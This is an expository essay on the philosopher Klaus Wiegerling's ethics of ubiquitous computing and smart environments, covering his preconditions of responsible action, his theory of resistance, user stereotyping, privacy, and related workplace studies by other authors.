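# Klaus Wiegerling's ethics of ubiquitous computing and smart environments

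## Ubiquitous computing and the conditions of responsible action

Klaus Wiegerling (born 1954) is a German philosopher of technology and media. Since the early 2000s he has written on the ethics of ubiquitous computing, the vision of computing built into everyday surroundings, available everywhere and hardly noticed by its users. He asks what happens to responsibility when rooms, tools and clothing can register what a person is doing and respond without being told to.

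Wiegerling studied philosophy, comparative literature and folklore in Mainz and took his doctorate in 1983, according to RelBib's library record *Wiegerling, Klaus 1954-*. He taught at Stuttgart from 1992, at Kaiserslautern from the winter of 1993/94 and at Karlsruhe from 2011, according to his own list of courses, *Seminare und Vorlesungen* (2013). In Stuttgart he took part in Nexus, a research centre whose title his co-author Christoph Hubig gives in a list of publications as, in translation, "environment models for mobile context-aware systems". Context awareness is a system's ability to classify a situation from sensor data and stored data and to act on the result. Wiegerling studied it as a member of the project and co-wrote two Nexus reports of 2006, one on consistency and one on modelling mobility. He later turned to big data at Karlsruhe's institute for technology assessment. It is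 the subject of Wiegerling, Nerurkar and Wadephul's *Datafizierung und Big Data* (2020).

Wiegerling makes most of his arguments about smart surroundings in short pieces, and his *Bibliographie (Philosophie/Wissenschaft)* lists those up to 2013. "Claim and Reality of Mobile and Context-Aware Applications of the Internet" came out in 2004. His 2005 chapter for Nexus is about the user stereotype, the typical profile by which a system treats a person as a member of a group. In 2007 he wrote on parallel communication, a Stuttgart proposal for a second channel in which users can discuss and change what they have delegated to a system. That year he also edited a special issue of the *International Review of Information Ethics* with David Phillips of the University of Toronto. One of his 2008 texts is about ubiquitous computing as a "concrete utopia". He published a handbook article in 2013 and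 the English chapter "The Question of Ethics in Ambient Intelligence" in 2015. The chapter opens the part on ethics in Kinder-Kurlanda and Ehrwein Nihan's *Ubiquitous Computing in the Workplace*, a volume that grew out of Swiss workshops on "intelligent" working environments.

### One vision under several names

The idea of ubiquitous computing goes back to Mark Weiser of Xerox PARC, who set it out in *Scientific American* in 1991. *Ubiquitous Computing*, a technology assessment for the German parliament by Friedewald, Raabe and colleagues (2009), opens with his motto, "The most profound technologies are those that disappear". It describes ordinary objects containing very small processors that have sensors and are linked by radio. These objects carry data on their location, surroundings and history. With a radio chip on every container, for instance, a haulier can track goods along the whole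 supply chain without manual scanning.

Writers disagree about how much the differences between the vision's names matter. Friedewald and colleagues treat the differences between ubiquitous computing, pervasive computing, ambient intelligence and the Internet of Things as mostly academic. Duquenoy and Whitehouse (2005) use "pervasive" for technology that is everywhere and for everyone, and "ubiquitous" for computers that vanish from sight. For ambient intelligence, they quote an industrial developer who describes a digital environment that is "sensitive, adaptive, and responsive to the presence of people". The philosopher of technology Philip Brey, in *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence* (2006), defines ambient intelligence more briefly as ubiquitous computing combined with intelligent user interfaces. Weil and Haarkötter, who edited the *International Review of Information Ethics*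 issue on the Internet of Things, trace that idea back to Weiser in *Ethics for the Internet of Things* (2014) and recall the issue that Phillips and Wiegerling had edited seven years earlier.

Wiegerling's view here is close to that of the German assessors. In the 2015 chapter, citing his 2011 book *Philosophie intelligenter Welten*, he holds that the terms ubiquitous computing, pervasive computing and ambient intelligence emphasize different aspects of one vision, not different technologies. He uses "ambient intelligence" to emphasize the social setting. The term covers the social and physical context of information, the confidential handling of personal data, input through objects other than a mouse or touch screen (such as a pen), and adaptation to each person's preferences.

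He gives the vision as a whole these characteristics:

- The interfaces between person and system disappear, and so does the hardware. An interface in this sense is the point at which someone notices a system and can give it orders.
- The system adapts, takes account of context and organises itself, so that much of its activity needs no instruction.
- It augments reality, which means that people meet their surroundings with information already added to them.
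- It is available everywhere and at any time.
- It connects global and local information with the situation in which a person has to act.

An engineer would recognise most of these features. The corresponding list in Friedewald and colleagues also includes context awareness, adaptation and tasks that run without the user's intervention, though it starts from decentralised, modular hardware and doesn't mention augmented reality. Wiegerling's own account contains some tension, because he lists new kinds of interface among the concerns of ambient intelligence and the disappearance of interfaces among the features of the whole. The two are compatible if the designer regards the pen as an interface while the person writing with it sees only a pen. On that reading, the input machinery remains but the user is no longer aware of it, and Wiegerling's ethical argument depends on this loss of awareness.

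He declines to define the terms more tightly than this because, he argues, their meaning changes with technical experience and with what a society wants. The research programmes of the 2000s support this view, since they differed in their social aims while using much the same hardware. As Friedewald and colleagues report, the European Commission long preferred "ambient intelligence" because the phrase put people's needs ahead of technical possibilities. Japan's programme, "u-Japan", was largely the work of industry and was individualistic, while South Korea's aimed more to benefit society as a whole. The United States funded the technology from the late 1990s without any comprehensive social vision.

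### How much of it exists

Wiegerling begins his article *Ubiquitous Computing* (2013), published in the *Handbuch Technikethik*, a German handbook on the ethics of technology, by explaining that the term refers to a vision in computer science rather than a concrete technology. In this vision, data processing is present everywhere and requires almost nothing of its users, who have no controls to learn or equipment to carry. The systems work almost invisibly in the background of people's activities. He adds that engineers had by then built only local solutions for particular applications, using a variety of computing and communications technologies.

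The state of the field at the time supports this. Friedewald and colleagues expected ubiquitous computing to come in two phases. In the first, which they believed was under way in 2009, firms would put radio chips on goods and documents. In the second, separate devices would merge into one network that could recognise its users and carry out some tasks by itself. Most of the chip projects in German car production were still pilots. Six years later the computer scientist Lorenz Hilty, whose essay follows Wiegerling's in the workplace volume, judged that smaller devices, satellite positioning and mobile networks had made the vision partly real. However, people still looked at screens, and cheap drones with cameras had arrived, which nobody had planned for.

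Wiegerling had drawn the same contrast between the dream and its realisation in 2007. In *Introduction to IRIE Vol. 8*, Phillips and Wiegerling describe the extreme form of the idea, in which information technology accompanies every action, guides and monitors people, and supplies what they need. Ubiquitous computing would then connect all things and become "a term for god, omniscient and omnipresent". They call this a fantasy. They write that, for technical, economic and other reasons, such systems will only ever take effect in "pockets", and they name military sites, factories, offices and hospitals as the places where research was concentrating.

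They still wanted the ethical work to begin before anyone could know how far the potential would be realised or where people would accept it. Economic and military motives were driving the research, and an ethical framework was meant to counterbalance them. This is a reasonable case for starting early, but an argument about a vision applies to a particular ward or warehouse only to the extent that the systems there match the vision. If a hospital's monitoring equipment has a visible display and an off switch, much of Wiegerling's criticism does not apply to it.

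Grunwald and Hillerbrand's second edition of the *Handbuch Technikethik* (2021) is a thorough update with nineteen additional chapters, including ones on big data, automated driving, 3D printing and value sensitive design, a method for building ethical values into technology from the start. Big data and automated driving overlap with what the older term "ubiquitous computing" covered, namely data that systems gather in passing and machines that respond to a situation without a command. The sentence about local, application-specific solutions is best read as a judgement from 2013.

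### Who acts, in what reality, and with what choice

Most writing on the ethics of computing begins with values that a technology may harm. Brey, for example, examines ambient intelligence in terms of freedom and privacy. Wiegerling starts earlier, with three basic questions. He writes in the 2015 chapter that every ethical discourse contains these questions, although they are not, strictly speaking, ethical.

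One condition of responsible action concerns the identity of the person who acts. Holding someone responsible means connecting an act to the person who did it, and this requires that the person's identity be sufficiently unified. Wiegerling says that someone whose identity is weakened is "not necessarily accountable", and gives schizophrenia as an example. The example is blunt, because a diagnosis does little to establish whether someone is accountable for a particular act, but his "not necessarily" allows for this.

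Wiegerling also considers the reality in which the person acts. He means *Wirklichkeit*, the connected and culturally shaped world of action, as distinct from *Realität*, the things concretely given; English uses "reality" for both. To act, people need a working grasp of this world that meets the demands of everyday life, not a metaphysical theory of it. He links this grasp to Husserl's *Lebenswelt*, or lifeworld, the world that people take for granted and from which the sciences derive their more abstract ones.

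His example is a theatre spectator who sees the murder of Wallenstein, the assassinated general of the Thirty Years' War whom Friedrich Schiller made the hero of a trilogy of plays. The spectator must know that it is not proper to intervene. She may fully accept that one should help the victim of an attack, but she cannot work out from this principle whether she is seeing an attack. She has to know already that she is in a theatre, what a theatre is and what people do there. If she gets that wrong, she will do something absurd with the best of moral intentions. The opposite mistake would be worse. A witness who takes a real stabbing for street theatre does nothing, even though all her moral convictions are intact.

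The example also explains why he thinks smart surroundings matter here. The spectator determines for herself what kind of situation this is and what response would be fitting. A context-aware system does a little of this for its user. If it does so invisibly, the user acts on an interpretation of the situation that she did not make and had no occasion to check.

Wiegerling writes that people can be responsible only for an action they have chosen. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a driver who causes a collision by forgetting to look in the mirror is to blame without having chosen anything. One can repair the claim by requiring instead that the person could have acted otherwise, as the driver could have by looking. This seems closer to what Wiegerling has in mind, because later in the chapter he equates having no alternative with having no choice. But someone can choose without having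 an alternative. In John Locke's example, a man gladly stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked; he has chosen to stay, though he could not have left. Someone whose surroundings quietly arrange what he would have wanted anyway is in a similar position. Wiegerling would consider this person less free, and for that he needs the stronger condition that alternatives really be open.

Wiegerling calls the three questions meta-ethical because their meaning is epistemological or logical, not normative. Philosophers more often use the word for inquiries into what moral terms mean and whether there are moral facts. His questions are more about what must be in place before anyone can sensibly praise, blame or advise. This affects the kind of objection he can make. Encryption or a consent form can answer the complaint that a sensor network violates privacy. But if the network blurs a person's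 sense of what situation he is in, his consent is itself in doubt, because consenting is also an action that requires him to know what he is doing and be able to refuse.

The title of a 2008 conference paper in Wiegerling's bibliography refers to "the two basic questions of ethics", rather than three, and connects them with the disappearance of the interface in ambient intelligence. He had therefore linked the foundations of ethics to the vanishing interface seven years before the chapter. There he argues that smart environments alter the experience of *Wirklichkeit*, the formation of identity and the possibility of choice because they remove some of the resistance that the world ordinarily offers to a person's will.

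The scheme has two limits. First, all three conditions come in degrees, and Wiegerling does not say how far a system must weaken them before responsibility lapses. People who rely on glasses, diaries or a spouse's help are still accountable. Second, the scheme covers only the user. When a user has lost the choice, the firm that designed the system and the employer who installed it still know who they are, what they are doing and what else they might have done. Some of the responsibility may therefore have moved to them.

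### Philosophy as criticism

Wiegerling acknowledges that his approach is one-sided. At the start of the chapter, he writes that philosophy has tasks of mediation and orientation, but that its most important task is "a negative one", the criticism of current ideas and visions, even those that people hope will lead to a better life. He therefore says almost nothing about the good that such systems might do. He does not want to reject them entirely, however, and at the end he challenges only some parts of the vision.

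The same volume includes examples of the benefits he sets aside. Juan De Paz and colleagues at the University of Salamanca describe software that helps disabled people do their jobs. According to European figures they cite, 78 per cent of severely disabled people between 16 and 64 do not work, and only 16 per cent of those with restrictions at work receive any assistance there. Guy Voirin of the Swiss research centre CSEM presents a firefighter's suit with sensors for heart rate, breathing, outside temperature and carbon monoxide, which sends its readings to a command post and warns the wearer by sound or light. Software of the Salamanca kind may make it possible for a disabled person to have a job and the choices that come with it. The suit helps the firefighter understand the situation in which he has to act, and its alarm is an interface that nobody could overlook. By Wiegerling's own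 three conditions, then, a system can strengthen responsible action as well as weaken it, and a purely negative inquiry will miss the ways in which it does so.

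## Invisible interfaces and the loss of resistance

Engineers have long taken it as a sign of success when people stop noticing a technology. Wiegerling's example, in his chapter for Kinder-Kurlanda and Ehrwein Nihan, is a pair of perfectly fitting glasses, which the wearer comes to treat almost as a natural part of herself. Designers of smart systems aim for the same fit. Wiegerling thinks this is the wrong standard for them, and his argument runs as follows:

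1. People traditionally judged a technology well introduced once it no longer drew attention to itself.
2. Smart systems, unlike glasses, act without an order and select which aspects of a thing the user meets, often the economic ones.
3. If such a system is also unobtrusive, its effects become invisible, and the user meets only things that it has already prepared.
4. People can control something, and so answer for its effects, only if they are aware of it.
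5. An unnoticed smart system therefore takes control, and responsibility with it, away from the user.

The second and third steps of the argument work only together, because the problem arises when a system both runs unseen and selects things for its user. A sewer does only the first, and a pushy shop assistant only the second. Wiegerling accepts this at the end of the chapter, where he grants that many technologies work in the background and says that the problem is with the quasi-autonomous ones.

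His fourth step is too strong. Someone who wears glasses is unaware of them most of the day but still controls them, because she can take them off when she sees badly. "Aware" must therefore mean that she could notice the thing if she had reason to. This weaker claim still supports his conclusion, since a user who doesn't know that a system has filtered a list of offers has no reason to look for the filter. Wiegerling mentions two further obstacles. The effects often come late, so the user cannot connect them with their cause, and systems exchange and trade data, which makes it hard to trace how any one of them reached a conclusion.

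Awareness is also not enough for control. Wiegerling compares the danger to Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it. The apprentice can see the flood, but he doesn't know the word that would stop the broom. Similarly, a display that only reports what a system is doing lets people notice the system but not give it orders, and the ability to give orders may be harder to restore. In *Technische Autonomie und das Problem der Widerständigkeit* (2024), Wiegerling wrote that networked systems had become so complex that even specialists could intervene only at isolated points, and that people could leave them only by giving up information, options and company.

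### Reality as what resists

Wiegerling adds a theory of reality, which the five steps do not require, because he believes that the user loses more than control. In the 2015 chapter, *Wirklichkeit*, the world in which people act, resists a person's will to form or change it and connects the concretely given pieces of *Realität*.

Wiegerling takes the idea of resistance from the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey, who asked in an 1890 treatise where our belief in the reality of the external world comes from. Dilthey answered that we experience something other than ourselves when an obstacle checks our impulse to do something, and that we don't arrive at the belief by reasoning from sensations alone. Wiegerling makes resistance a mark of *Wirklichkeit*, whereas Dilthey's title uses the word *Realität*.

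Wiegerling illustrates the connecting feature by saying that a person in the Australian bush has a completely different *Wirklichkeit* from a person in Central Europe. The connections form a horizon, the background against which a single thing appears as the thing it is. This horizon comes from a culture, and no individual makes it alone. In *Exposition einer Theorie der Widerständigkeit*, Wiegerling (2021) distinguishes the two concepts by how each can fail. A drunk man who thinks the floor is swaying is wrong about a piece of *Realität*, but the rest of his world stays in place. When someone loses *Wirklichkeit*, the connections themselves collapse, often with serious psychological upheaval.

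On this account, a system that augments reality connects the things around the user in a way that its makers assume will help, so Wiegerling calls augmented reality an expression of *Wirklichkeit*. But it also removes resistance. His abstract also speaks of "a loss of the horizon", which fits this analysis badly, because the user still has a horizon, although somebody else has drawn it from what Wiegerling calls a very particular part of a culture.

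Dilthey's argument explains how belief in the outside world arises, but it doesn't follow that the belief weakens when a person meets fewer daily obstacles. A guest in a well-run hotel meets hardly any and does not begin to doubt the outside world. Wiegerling needs a stronger argument, because he holds that technology which hides or steers around resistance brings a loss of *Wirklichkeit* that can extend to psychopathology. In 2024 he connected this with people who can no longer tell levels of *Wirklichkeit* apart, and referred to his 2011 book. This account of loss is the weakest part of the theory, and he cites no clinical study in either paper.

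The claim also depends on the kind of resistance. The chapter names three kinds, which are "hyletic" (material, from the Greek for matter), social and ideal. In the later theory, examples of material resistance include a stone in the road and an arm that has gone to sleep. Social resistance includes disapproval, public authorities and the hand of a mother who holds a toddler back from a fall. Ideal resistance comes from the rules of logic, which no theorist can break. Wiegerling adds psychological resistance, as when conscience or a trauma prevents someone from acting. Smart systems cannot remove all of these equally. A heating system can take away the cold, and software might smooth over a disagreement before either party notices it, but no device can make a contradiction true; at most, it can save the user the work of finding it.

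### Identity, competence and otherness

Wiegerling derives personal identity from two experiences of resistance. In the first, other people recognise some of a person's actions and refuse to recognise others. In the second, the person acquires competence, meaning the routines and techniques that let her carry out her intentions and make the world's resistance bearable. He expects people to develop less competence and their identity to suffer when the boundaries and hierarchies of systems are invisible.

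Phillips and Wiegerling made an early, more cautious version of this claim in 2007. They wrote that "in certain sense" ubiquitous computing diminishes "the confrontational character of reality" by disappearing. They feared specifically for the skills that people need to contest how a system classifies them and their situation. By 2021 Wiegerling's worry was much broader, and included the sense of direction that drivers may lose to navigation devices and the mental arithmetic that people may lose to calculators.

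Wiegerling doesn't say which competences matter to identity. Someone who never learns to divide in her head may still become a good engineer, and her identity doesn't seem to suffer. The argument from recognition is more convincing. Suppose an office system quietly softens a rude message before it goes out. The recipient then sends a friendly reply to something the sender did not write. The sender never learns that her original message would have given offence, and she loses the chance to learn something about herself from the recipient's refusal.

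Wiegerling connects resistance with otherness (*Fremdheit*), the experience of meeting something not already fitted to oneself. The title of his 2008 essay, *Widerständigkeit und Fremdheit*, pairs the two, and the essay places them in the context of culture and its media. In the 2021 paper, he bases the connection on the claim that people can find support and direction only through something other than themselves, as ancient sailors steered by the morning star. When a listener visibly fails to understand, the speaker has to try again. People even seek out a friend's intellectual resistance to clarify their own opinions. If designers fit a person's surroundings to her in advance, she gets back what the system already attributes to her, and such corrections become rarer. This applies more to things and selected information than to people, since a colleague in a smart office can still say no.

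In the chapter, Wiegerling extends the argument to implants and prostheses that exchange data with an intelligent environment. The skin would then no longer be the body's outer border, and a system inside the body could filter the resistance of the world before the person experienced it. People would be aware of what they should be aware of according to the system's reason. He says that this will happen "possibly or even probably", and speculates about a future being without an individual history.

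Existing cochlear implants are more reassuring. They process sound before it reaches the auditory nerve, but the wearer can take off the external part and notice the difference. They also let her hear other people's objections. Being able to suspend a filter and compare seems to matter more than whether the filter sits inside the body.

### Relief that nobody perceives

Wiegerling accepts that people have always used technology to reduce resistance, and that they would have little culture without it. He calls the reduction of resistance "the sine qua non condition for any cultural progress" and denies that anyone must form an identity in a permanent struggle with everyday obstacles. He objects when people cannot perceive how resistance is being reduced, because they then have no chance of controlling the process.

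This reply saves the argument but narrows it considerably. If only perceptibility matters, a house with a clear display and a manual override is acceptable however much it does for its occupants. The examples of lost skill also need a separate justification, because a navigation device gives the driver spoken directions and a calculator sits in plain view. If these tools erode competence, making them more visible would not help.

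Within a few lines of the chapter, Wiegerling also moves between two different losses, a "possible loss of perception of resistance" and a resistance that is "no longer present". Suppose that a route planner steers a driver around a flooded road without telling her. The flood is still there, and if the planner fails on the next trip she may drive into it unprepared. A heating system that keeps a room warm, by contrast, actually removes the cold. Only the driver has a false picture of her surroundings, and Wiegerling's argument about control fits her case much better.

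His later theory blurs this distinction at first because it treats resistance as a relation, not a property of things. A large stone is a considerable obstacle to a car but hardly any to a tank, and water hurts an unpractised diver but not a trained one. Taken alone, this view might seem to imply that a flood the driver never meets offers her no resistance. Wiegerling also finds resistance where no one's will is involved, for instance in the vegetative life of an organism, so he can still say that the flood was there. In 2024 he wrote that resistance never disappears completely and that technology shifts and transforms it. "Loss of resistance" is then best understood to mean that a person no longer encounters it.

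Technology itself also produces resistance. The 2024 paper refers to Heidegger's observation that a craftsman notices a tool when it fails to serve, and adds that even the most adaptive technology will offer resistance. Hilty quotes a 2006 forecast by IBM, the reinsurer Swiss Re and the Swiss Centre for Technology Assessment that a smart environment will misread its users' intentions, and that they will acquire "tricks" to let it know what they want, or even cheat it to avoid reactions they do not want. These users would be developing competence by dealing with an obstacle, which is how Wiegerling believes identities form. But a breakdown helps only if people recognise it. They can tell when a heater stays cold, but a job seeker has nothing to alert her when a system wrongly leaves a job off her list of vacancies.

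### Older worries about computers

Hilty's contribution to the volume, *Ethical Issues in Ubiquitous Computing* (2015), lets readers judge how much of this is new. Hilty compared the issues in three studies published by the Swiss Centre for Technology Assessment between 2003 and 2012 with those in ten volumes of proceedings from "Human Choice and Computers", a conference series that began in 1974. The studies covered pervasive computing, the growing independence of computers, and technologies for locating people and things. He used another researcher's analysis of word frequencies as a guide to the proceedings.

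Every major issue in the three studies had a counterpart in the older debate, under the headings of autonomy, responsibility or distributive justice. Hilty acknowledges that he had worked on two of the three studies and that his matching involved subjective judgement. Such broad headings also make a match easy to find. Still, participants in the second conference, in 1979, were already discussing who would be responsible for "computer decisions", more than a decade before Weiser described ubiquitous computing.

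Hilty does find new aspects at a more concrete level. Virtual realities now have direct physical effects in fields such as surgery, automatic identification has become ubiquitous, and technology can act paternalistically where one person depends on another, as a child does on a parent. The aspect closest to Wiegerling's argument is the "dissipation" of responsibility: when harm arises from a complex network of hardware and software, it is difficult to identify what or who caused it, and a machine's promise is worthless because a machine cannot feel an obligation.

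Hilty's problem differs from the one in Wiegerling's five steps, where the user cannot take responsibility because she has not noticed the system. In Hilty's case, everyone may be aware of the system and still be unable to say who is responsible, and a better interface would do little about that. Hilty also points to research suggesting that the same technology can improve accountability in organisations. This is plausible wherever sensors record who did what, although the records may benefit managers more than workers.

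Hilty's list does not include the loss of resistance, and by 2006 other writers had also raised the practical concerns without relying on it. Brey argued that ambient intelligence can limit freedom and autonomy, although designers often intend it to enhance freedom and control. Crutzen (2006), in *Invisibility and the Meaning of Ambient Intelligence*, distinguished mental, physical and methodical invisibility and considered their effects on designers as well as users. Wiegerling adds the claim that people need obstacles to become competent and identifiable persons. This claim needs its own justification, because the worry about control does not depend on it.

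### Support, dignity and the singular case

In the 2021 paper, Wiegerling tries to develop resistance into a theory of its own. Published criticism of the theory is hard to find, and the most useful correction is one he reports himself. The philosopher Otto Friedrich Bollnow argued in 1941 that every resistance has a corresponding *Widerhalt*, or support, and that support comes first, because a child's earliest experience is of being supported by its mother. Wiegerling doubts the example, since a child may recognise help only because it has also met resistance, at the latest in the shock of birth. He leaves open which comes first but accepts that the two belong together.

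He says support is something people can name concretely, such as a hand, a railing or the edge of a road, and he counts technical instruments among the things that provide it. Though he doesn't spell this out for smart environments, the railing is a better model for them than the glasses. It makes the stairs easier, anyone can see it, and people can choose whether to use it.

Wiegerling also holds that resistance is valuable only up to a point. He retells Italo Calvino's story of a city whose inhabitants mark their relationships with threads and ropes, using stronger ones for closer relationships, until nobody can move and they leave to build another city. A designer deciding how much a building should do for its occupants would need to know where the limit lies, and can't learn that from the story.

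Wiegerling stretches the theory furthest when he applies it to ethics. He describes dignity as resistance to treatment as a mere type or an item in a calculation, autonomy as resistance to rule by others, and subsidiarity, the principle that larger bodies should leave to people what they can do themselves, as resistance to incapacitation. He recasts his three preconditions of ethics in the same way. But a person's dignity gives others a moral reason to hold back, unlike the resistance a driver meets from a stone in the road. Calling both "resistance" does not explain this difference. The moral reason must come from somewhere else, presumably from the Kantian idea of the person as an end in himself, to which Wiegerling also appeals.

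Wiegerling returns to his dislike of types in the 2024 paper, which examines what engineers mean by "autonomous" technology. Following the philosopher Peter Janich, he requires an agent to take responsibility for consequences, set its own ends and choose means rationally. In his view, information systems meet only the last requirement. He then argues that such systems can deal with types but never with singular events. Any operation in one system must in principle be transferable to another, though he sets aside complications with quantum computers. A singular experience belongs to one person at one time and place, and science or technology can treat it as an object only by disregarding its particular quality.

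Wiegerling is right that no data record is the experience it describes, but the same is true of a doctor's notes or a friend's letter, which can still help with the individual case. Systems can also record one person's heartbeat at one particular moment, so a further argument is needed to show that they cannot respond well to what is unusual about her. Wiegerling argues that applying a rule to a situation requires practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, which "reason machines" lack because they reduce complex contexts to typical elements. This is partly an empirical claim, because people can test how well a system handles unusual cases. His example of software that paints in the style of van Gogh does not settle it, since a program asked to imitate one painter has no occasion to depart from his style.

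The claim that systems fail to capture what is singular about a person also bears on the theory of resistance, because it implies that the individual is herself an obstacle to them and that their adaptation to her will sometimes break down. A user with unusual habits will run into this failure and notice the system, while someone with nearly typical habits may never notice it.

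## Silent adaptation, privacy and control

In his chapter for the volume edited by Kinder-Kurlanda and Ehrwein Nihan, Wiegerling holds that a smart system treats each person as a typical user. Put in sequence, his remarks describe a system that senses a person, reduces her situation to stored types, assigns her a user stereotype, acts without being told to and exchanges the data with other systems. Engineers, by contrast, often present adaptive systems as a way to stop treating everyone the same. In the same volume, De Paz and colleagues say that users no longer accept a "one size fits all" solution and expect services to meet their individual needs.

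### How a system classifies a person

The following example is not Wiegerling's own. A company's smart office records movements with door badges and motion sensors, reads the staff's calendars and shows each employee a list of internal projects to join. One employee leaves at half past three on most days and declines late meetings because she is taking a project management course across town. The system classifies her as preferring light duties and leaves a demanding project in another city off her list, although she is training for exactly this kind of work.

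The distortion begins with the sensors. In his 2007 media ethics article, *Ubiquitous Computing*, Hubig explains that a system's model of a situation contains only the features its sensors can register. An office system, for example, records when an employee left but not why. She may know about the badge reader, but she doesn't know which of her movements the system takes into account, and she has no way to enter her reason for leaving.

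The system then uses built-in strategies and information from the internet to interpret this reduced picture as a type of situation that calls for an "obvious" response. Hubig calls both the reduction and the interpretation decontextualisation. Wiegerling uses the word for reducing services, situations and behaviour to typical stored data. In the office, the system classifies the employee's early departures and declined meetings as "limited availability". She cannot see what other types the system contains, so she cannot point out that none of them fits her.

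According to Hubig, a user stereotype can come from two sources. Developers and providers may start from a profile of the people they expect to serve, including their assumed preferences. A system may also observe repeated use and model it as a routine. The office software might have come with a profile for employees who avoid extra work, and several weeks of early departures would then be enough to match her to it. Wiegerling adds that such users belong to an anonymous group they cannot leave, because they do not know they are in it.

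After what Wiegerling calls the "initial spark", the system does more and more without any order from the user. Hubig compares this with a beaten path through rough country, which also relieves walkers of a problem by leading them around difficult ground. But walkers can see the path and decide to leave it, while a ubiquitous system relieves its users even of the decision to hand the task over. The employee never asked anyone to select projects for her, and she cannot reject a recommendation made by leaving something out.

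Finally, systems exchange and trade the data. Suppose the company's staff-planning software imports the label "limited availability" without the sensor readings behind it. The employee might tell her manager about the course and get her project list corrected, but the label could still count against her when she is next considered for promotion, and neither of them would know where it came from.

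### Context awareness through decontextualisation

Wiegerling's paradox is that a system becomes aware of context by removing context. People also reduce situations to types, as when a receptionist notes that a colleague "left early", so the paradox is not a contradiction. But the receptionist can ask why the colleague left, and can recognise an answer as relevant even if nobody anticipated it. The office system can use only the features and types that its designers allowed for or that it has learned from earlier cases.

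More sensing could restore some of the lost context, but it would require closer surveillance and so reduce privacy, and the system would still have to sort people into types. With location data, for example, the system could detect that the employee goes to a college, but it might classify her as preparing to leave the company.

A stereotype that a system learns from one person's habits is less obviously a stereotype, since it need not involve a group. Hubig is right to include it, because the system treats the person as a typical instance of her own past. This works badly when she changes, because the system keeps supplying results that suit her old interests. Hubig points out that people often realise their interests have changed only when they become dissatisfied with results they used to accept.

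The claim about group membership is also slightly too strong. The employee could leave the group by accident, for instance if her course ended and she began staying until six, but she cannot leave it deliberately or dispute the grounds on which the system put her there. Even people who know they belong to a group cannot always leave it. They cannot leave their age group, for example, but they can argue about whether age should matter for a particular purpose.

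### What behaviour reveals about desires

Johnny Søraker and Philip Brey criticise the same kind of inference without relying on Wiegerling's theory of reality. In their essay for the 2007 journal issue, as Phillips and Wiegerling summarise it, they object to the behaviourist assumptions behind the design of ubiquitous computing. Behaviourists hold that mental states such as desires consist of observable behaviour or dispositions to behave in certain ways. If this were true, a system with enough sensors could detect what people want.

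In 1957 the philosopher Peter Geach gave a well-known reason to doubt this, which is that what people do depends on their beliefs and desires together. The employee may leave early because she wants light duties, or because she is ambitious and believes the course will help her career. Behaviour also depends on the available options. Someone who takes the stairs every day may dislike lifts or may work in a building without one.

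The office software makes the problem worse by influencing the evidence it relies on. The employee does not apply for the project in the other city because she has never heard of it, and the software can treat this as further evidence that she prefers light duties. A company could test for this error by showing a sample of its staff the full list and comparing their choices with the system's predictions. The objection also applies to visible systems, so a better interface alone would not answer it.

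### Privacy and the freedom not to be typed

Privacy plays a small part in Wiegerling's 2015 chapter, but his bibliography lists earlier work on it. In its title, a 2002 essay places privacy in a "submedial" area and connects it with a totalitarian claim of the media. A 2013 essay deals with changing ideas of private and public in an age of networked media. The references in his handbook entry *Ubiquitous Computing* include an article he wrote with Heesen, Siemoneit and Hubig for a 2008 volume on informational trust. Its title means "ubiquitous computer, singular human being", and this contrast between a computer that is everywhere and a person who exists only once fits his objection to types.

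Heesen and Siemoneit (2007), two of Wiegerling's co-authors, distinguish three forms of privacy in *Opportunities for privacy and trust in the development of ubiquitous computing*. Decisional privacy concerns a person's freedom to decide. Local privacy protects the home, information about where someone is, and the integrity of the body. Informational privacy is control over information about oneself.

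Data protection mainly serves informational privacy by regulating who may collect data, for what purpose, how long they may keep it and to whom they may pass it on. The freedom not to be typed fits better under decisional privacy, and a system can violate it without breaking any data rule. Every record in the smart office may be accurate and secure, and the employee may have consented to all of them. If she asked for a copy of her data, she would receive a correct list of the times she left. The system went wrong in what it inferred from that list and in withholding an option as a result.

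The two protections can conflict. If the employee shares less about herself, the system has to rely more on assumptions about people like her. Refusing to share also reveals information. Heesen and Siemoneit use the example of a service that shows users' locations to friends and colleagues. A user who lets some people see her location and blocks others leaves a record of how she ranks her relationships. Hubig similarly notes that third parties can learn something from the fact that a person has covered her tracks or declined to use a system.

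European law reflects this division imperfectly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people access to data about themselves and, with exceptions, a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The effect of one project missing from a list is probably not significant enough to qualify, although many such omissions could shape a career.

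Heesen and Siemoneit have a different worry about decisional privacy from Wiegerling's. They expect people to experience intelligent surroundings as a social counterpart, both assistant and spy, and to adjust their behaviour to its reactions. This happens only if people know, or at least suspect, that something is watching them. An employee who knows about the badge reader might stay until five just to look committed. In Wiegerling's case the user notices nothing and so has no reason to adjust. Both can happen in one office, because staff may know about the sensors but not the categories, and then they will adjust to rules they have only guessed.

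Heesen and Siemoneit connect freedom and privacy, which Brey keeps apart. They regard a protected private sphere as a precondition of free action, because people behave spontaneously only where others do not control the conditions. This explains why surveillance can be harmful even when nobody misuses the data. But if privacy includes all freedom of decision, a locked door also violates privacy, and the concept becomes too broad to be useful. Brey's distinction makes the employee's case easier to describe, because the system reduced her freedom but may have revealed nothing about her.

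A general right never to be sorted into types would be impossible to honour. Doctors classify symptoms, and legislators set a minimum driving age even though some younger people would drive well. However, these categories are public, and people can challenge them. A more defensible version of Wiegerling's demand is that people should be able to learn which types affect their options and to object when a type does not fit.

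### Transparency for management or for users

Employers also ask for transparency, but they usually mean something else by it. In the workplace volume, the anthropologist Katharina Kinder-Kurlanda and the management researcher Daniel Boos describe two projects in which they used interviews and observation to study how such technology was introduced.

The first was a study of British road construction and maintenance between 2005 and 2009. Several layers of contractors shared the work, and clients and insurers wanted proof of who had done what and when. One company had therefore put satellite tracking into its gritting lorries. Managers could supervise drivers more closely, but drivers could also use the data to prove their innocence. In one court case, the data confirmed that a driver involved in an accident had not been speeding. Managers spoke of a growing "blame culture" and wanted records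 as a defence against lawsuits.

The other project, which ran from 2007 to 2009, developed ways to prove that products such as luxury watches were genuine. A sales assistant might read a radio chip in a watch when selling it or accepting it for repair. Shop managers feared that a visible check would spoil the atmosphere and suggest distrust of the customer, so the project partners discussed how to hide it. Sales staff would also have to react to an alert during a sale, and they could not do so without embarrassing the customer.

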